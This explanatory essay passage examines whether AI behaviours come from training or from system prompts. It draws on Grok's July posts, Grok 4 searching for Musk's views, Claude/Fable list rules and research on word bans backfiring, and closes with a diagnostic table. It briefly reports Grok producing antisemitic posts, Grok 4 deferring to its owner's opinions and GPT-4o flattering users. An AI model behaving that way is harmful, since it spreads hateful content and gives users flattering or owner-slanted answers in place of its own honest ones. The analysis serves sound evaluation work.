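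Removing lines from the prompt and observing the result is the right method, but xAI did not publish how often the behavior occurred. Outsiders could see when the posts started and stopped, but they could not repeat the experiments on the same prompt because the line about offending people had never been in the published history, as Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. Blaming the prompt also suited xAI, since an outdated instruction is less worrying than a badly trained model.

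xAI's instruction to reflect the tone of a post closely resembles ChatGPT's old line about matching the user's vibe. xAI found that its instruction was partly responsible for the behavior, while OpenAI said its own was not the cause. A reader could not have predicted this difference from the wording alone.

Grok's training also contributed to its toxic posts in July. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the posts didn't surprise him because developers initially train language models on unfiltered online data. None of xAI's three prompt lines mentions Jews or Hitler. The prompt can explain why the posts began on 8 July, but the model must have learned such language elsewhere, and a model with different training might have refused to echo it.

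A week later, xAI described a clearer mixture of causes in its new model, Grok 4. According to the company's statement, quoted in Willison (2025), when someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but it identified itself as Grok 4 by xAI and so searched for what the company or Musk had said. The prompt may have supplied the name, since an extracted copy began by identifying the model as Grok, built by xAI. The tendency to then search for Musk's opinions probably came from the weights, because xAI pointed to no instruction asking for it.

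Grok 4 also searched the web when people asked for its surname, since it had none, and its offensive answer came from the "MechaHitler" meme it found there. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI responded by changing the system prompt. A reader of the new lines could correctly infer that something had gone wrong, but would be mistaken to attribute the surname answer to the weights alone.

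### Claude's list rules and dense prose

A system prompt rule that suppresses one fault can create another. Breunig describes Fable 5 and Opus 5 as "terrible writers" that pack curt points into dense paragraphs, like bulleted lists without the bullets. He thinks the system prompt was partly responsible because it discouraged bullets without giving a reason.

The Fable 5 prompt allowed unrequested lists only when the content was complex enough that "they're essential for clarity". It banned bullets from reports and explanations unless the person asked for a list. It also recommended writing lists inside sentences, as in "some things include: x, y, and z", which is close to the style that Breunig dislikes. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic dropped the ban and the recommendation, and allowed lists wherever "they help with clarity". It also explained that formatting can make a friendly or emotional chat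 feel too formal.

Breunig's explanation is plausible, but he reports no test of it, and his own complaint provides some evidence against it. He found the same fault in Opus 5, even though the July prompt for that model already allowed lists that "help with clarity". Strict wording can't explain the fault in that model, so training probably contributed to the style. Perhaps the models learned to think up answers as separate points, and the Fable 5 rule then forced those points into paragraphs.

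Comparing the two Fable apps wouldn't show whether training or the prompt causes the behavior, because the weights differ and Anthropic changed other rules at the same time. Under the Fable 5.1 prompt, answers should be brief and every word should "mean something different and additive". That instruction could make prose denser even as the new list rule loosens it.

A better test would use Fable 5 alone, through the API. The tester would request the same explanations under four conditions:

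- the published Fable 5 prompt;
- that prompt without its section on lists;
- that prompt with the Fable 5.1 section on lists in its place;
- no system prompt.

Readers who don't know which condition produced an answer would then rate how hard it is to follow. Removing the rule will probably turn some paragraphs into lists, so readers should rate the remaining paragraphs separately. If those paragraphs are easier to follow without the rule, Breunig is right that the rule was part of the problem. If they are just as clipped, the rule affected the layout and the clipped style comes from the weights.

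Breunig also mentions Mike Taylor, a reviewer whose instructions for making slides gave terrible results with Fable. Taylor deleted a good part of them and got much better slides. One person's experience with slides is weak evidence about lists, but it shows how a user could blame a model for a fault that old instructions caused.

### Whether naming a forbidden word makes it more likely

A ban may also cause the behavior it forbids. A rule against a word puts that word into the text the model continues, which can make the model more likely to use it. Researchers call this effect priming. The rule can also make the model avoid the word, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

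In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with 2,500 questions that each had an obvious one-word answer. One version of each question asked for the answer, and the other added an instruction not to use that word. Rana calculated how probable the word was in both versions and collected 16 answers to the version of each question with the ban, or 40,000 in total.

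The model disobeyed more often when the forbidden answer was more natural. The forbidden word appeared in 5 percent of answers when its probability without the ban was below 20 percent, and in 44 percent when that probability was at least 80 percent. The ban often failed in the second group, but that is not evidence that it backfired, because it still cut the word's frequency from at least 80 percent to 44 percent.

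A ban backfires only if the forbidden word is more probable with the ban than without it. Rana found this in 27 percent of the questions where the model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word, and in 13 percent of the others. That is about 410 of the 2,500 questions in total, or 16 percent.

The risk that a ban would make a word more likely was greatest for words the model was unlikely to use anyway. In 942 of the 1,004 questions about such words, the model avoided the word, and the ban lowered its probability by an average of 2 percentage points. In the other 62, the model gave the forbidden answer, and the ban had raised the word's probability by an average of 41 points. The average change over all 1,004 questions was therefore close to zero.

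In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in nine open models, which they called "ironic rebound" after the human tendency to think of something when trying not to. Their 5,000 prompts introduced a topic, forbade one word and then added up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The forbidden word was most probable soon after the ban, especially when the added text was about the same topic. One of the largest models, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no rebound.

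This result is weaker evidence of backfiring than Rana's. Mann and colleagues mainly compared a recent ban with one followed by a lot of text, so the word may have been more probable after the recent ban only because the prompt had just mentioned it. A control prompt that named the word without forbidding it would separate the effect of the ban from the effect of the mention. They also measured probabilities rather than written replies, and several of their models, such as GPT-2, had no training in following instructions.

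The two studies disagree about which parts of a model affect whether it uses a forbidden word. A model processes text in a series of layers. Mann and colleagues switched off individual attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier text, and found that a small number in the middle layers made the forbidden word more likely, while early layers tended to suppress it. Rana found that whether Qwen obeyed depended on its last layers, from 22 to 27. In those layers, attention made the forbidden word less likely, and the other main component, the feed-forward network, made it more likely. When the model disobeyed, the feed-forward network's effect was stronger and attention's effect was weaker.

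To check that these layers mattered, Rana replaced the model's internal state near the end of its processing with the state from the version without a ban. The replacement raised the word's probability by up to 38 points where the ban had worked and lowered it by up to 15 points where the ban had failed. The decrease is what one would expect if the ban had primed the word.

Rana found that the model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90 percent of the failures, but also in 93 percent of the successes, so this difference does not explain why the model disobeyed. An earlier version of the paper had not measured how often its proposed signs of failure appeared in successes. Rana corrected this and several other errors and reran all the experiments.

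Neither study placed a ban in a long system prompt and counted the word in ordinary answers, so their rates don't apply directly to Claude or Codex. The results are still a reason for caution about lists of forbidden words. A developer may ban a word the model rarely uses, to keep the model from substituting it for a more common banned word, and the ban could then make the rare word more frequent. Rana suggests banning a category or describing what the model should do instead, but did not test either. A removal test would reveal a rule that backfires, because the word would become rarer without the rule.

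### Patterns that separate the causes

A single comparison with and without the whole system prompt can mislead, because a behavior that stops might have come from any line in the prompt, and one that continues might depend on search results or the user's messages. The table applies only if the tester kept those results and messages the same. Its column for mixtures covers behavior that needs both a trained tendency and an instruction that brings out that tendency or changes its form.

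| Check | Trained quirk | Prompt-made behavior | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model without a system prompt | Continues | Stops or nearly stops | Becomes rarer or takes another form |
| Remove a line suspected of encouraging it | Changes little | Becomes much rarer | Becomes rarer, though some may remain |
| Remove a rule against it | Becomes more common, if the rule was working | Becomes rarer, if the rule was backfiring | The old habit returns and the rule's side effect fades |
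| Keep the prompt and use an earlier version of the model | Becomes rarer, if the quirk is new | Stays about as common | Becomes rarer, and the line has less effect |
| Give the same line to an unrelated model | Usually doesn't appear | Often appears | Appears only if that model has a similar tendency |
| Look at what changed when it began | The weights | The prompt | Either one, with the other already in place |
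| Likely example | GPT-4o's flattery | Grok's "white genocide" replies | Grok 4's searches for Musk's views |
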